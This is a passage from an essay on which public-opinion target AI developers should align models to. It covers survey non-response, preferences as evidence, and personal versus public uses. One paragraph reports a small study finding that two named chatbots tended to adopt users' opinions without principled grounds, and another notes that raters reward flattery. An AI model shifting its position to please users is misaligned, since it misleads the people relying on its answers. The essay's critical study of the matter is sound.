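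These results are encouraging for procedures, but they are themselves stated answers about imaginary situations. People who say in a questionnaire that they would accept losing on abortion don't have to live with the loss. Answers about AI may also depend on whether people picture a chatbot or something from a film. Still, the results suggest that developers should not treat people's willingness to accept the result of a debate as agreement to accept an AI's prediction of that result.

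Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that when people with harmful values follow a procedure, they may simply endorse those values. Democracies deal with this partly by protecting some rights from ordinary majorities. That is a reasonable solution for AI as well, but it means the procedure cannot be the only source of authority.

### Recording "no opinion"

If Ruth has no view, the most accurate record is that she has none. Similarly, when the public has no settled view, an AI that sets out the arguments without taking a side seems more faithful to public opinion than one that sides with the winner of a close poll. This might seem to imply that developers should collect opinions only from people who have them.

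Adam Berinsky, a political scientist, has shown why that can be unfair. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), he studied what Americans said in a 1992 survey about government efforts to integrate schools by race. His statistical models indicated that some opponents answered "don't know" to hide an unpopular opinion, so the poll overstated support for integration. As a check, he applied the same method to polls before New York's 1989 mayoral election, which made David Dinkins the city's first black mayor. The method predicted the result more accurately than the polls' own percentages did.

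In *Silent Voices* (2002), Berinsky found a different bias in opinions about the welfare state. Poorer people, who would be expected to support it, more often gave no opinion, partly because they had fewer of the resources that help people form and express one. Leaving them out gave more weight to opponents of a larger role for government. Their silence reflected an unequal chance to develop a view, rather than the reluctance to admit one found in the first case.

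Excluding people who are unsure can produce a majority that doesn't exist in the whole public. Suppose 40 per cent of people say yes, 30 per cent say no and 30 per cent say they don't know. Among those who gave an opinion, yes leads by 57 to 43. But if two-thirds of the people who said "don't know" lean towards no and the rest lean towards yes, the whole public is split 50–50.

Berinsky's method uses other people's answers to estimate what silent respondents would say, but a developer who used it to assign Ruth an opinion would be acting as her guardian. The estimates are better used as a warning that silent respondents differ from the rest. A model reporting the poll can give all three percentages, which includes uncertain respondents without assigning them an opinion.

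Decision-makers can't always leave a question open, though. A hospital with one kidney to transplant has to choose who gets it. A government that postpones a decision on legal status leaves the present law in force, which suits some people much better than others. "No opinion" describes many people's views well, but it gives no guidance when someone has to act.

### Preferences as evidence

Some recent writers reject public opinion as the standard. Neuman treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as the final test of it, because they can be inconsistent, misinformed, sensitive to framing or adapted to oppression. Majority support does not make a discriminatory policy just.

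Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that no preference can override. Developers would train an AI to be competent within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let it adapt to people's differing values beyond that standard. They point out that people say they want honest AI but tend to reward flattery when they rate its responses.

The argument is strongest on facts, because public opinion does not change whether, for example, a vaccine works. It is weaker on law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. Kazeev and Phan accept this and defend predictable, impartial rules in general rather than every statute. They also describe the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they want, so the floor partly depends on considered judgments.

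The floor also leaves most of the original problem unsolved. An accurate, honest and law-abiding AI could support or oppose legal status for undocumented immigrants. This question falls under what Kazeev and Phan call legitimate value tradeoffs. A developer who wants to follow public opinion on it would still need a target.

Calling preferences "evidence" also leaves open what they are evidence of. Ruth's choices may be good evidence about what would suit her, weaker evidence about what she would think on reflection, and weaker still about what is just. Instability reduces their value as evidence in every case. But people's answers also matter for reasons other than their value as evidence. A citizen who votes badly still has a right to vote, and other people have no right to ignore her just because someone else has better judgment. Anyone who treats preferences purely as evidence has to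 explain why people should have a say even when experts would decide better.

### Whether the right target depends on the task

The arguments conflict partly because an AI can use opinions for different purposes. If a user asks what Americans think about legal status for undocumented immigrants, the AI should report what survey respondents said, whether or not their answers were wise, along with the question wording, the date and the share with no opinion. Giving the results of a deliberative poll instead, without saying so, would be a false report, even if those opinions were better informed.

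When an AI advises one person, say Ruth, the fact that 61 per cent of the public would do something is rarely a good reason for her to do it. Her own reasons matter more, and the AI can ask her about them, offer facts and let her reject its suggestions. This avoids most of the problems with relying on what a fully informed version of her would think, because the AI can give her an argument and hear her response instead of guessing it.

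In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that an assistant should keep reasonable disagreement visible and change its position for reasons, not because the user insists. A model that told each user what that user already believed could still represent every view across its answers overall. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that both models tended to follow users' opinions and rarely gave principled grounds for changing position. Newer models may do better, and the researchers acknowledge that people can disagree about which grounds are principled.

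Even one person can make conflicting requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. She made the first request to bind herself, so it is more than an earlier opinion. Ignoring the request would defeat its purpose, but she should still be able to cancel it. The assistant could remind her of the request and ask whether she wants to withdraw it, perhaps after a delay she had agreed to in advance. Carroll and colleagues observe that people often help one another acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that AI can too.

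A rule for everyone requires more justification because it also governs people who disagree with it and had no part in choosing it. This is the case when a company decides what its models may say about abortion or which requests they must refuse. The arguments for equal standing and against guardians apply fully here, as does the argument for a procedure that people can understand, challenge and repeat. Deliberation can improve the options and reveal objections to them, but it cannot by itself give the participants, or the company that invited them, the right to decide for everyone else.

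These tasks overlap in practice. A chatbot that helps millions of people think about immigration advises each of them individually, but together its answers may shift public opinion, and next year's poll will then record the shift. A developer could overlook that influence by treating every conversation as private advice. But if the developer treats them all as public acts, the chatbot could end up withholding a frank answer that Ruth asked for and could easily have rejected.
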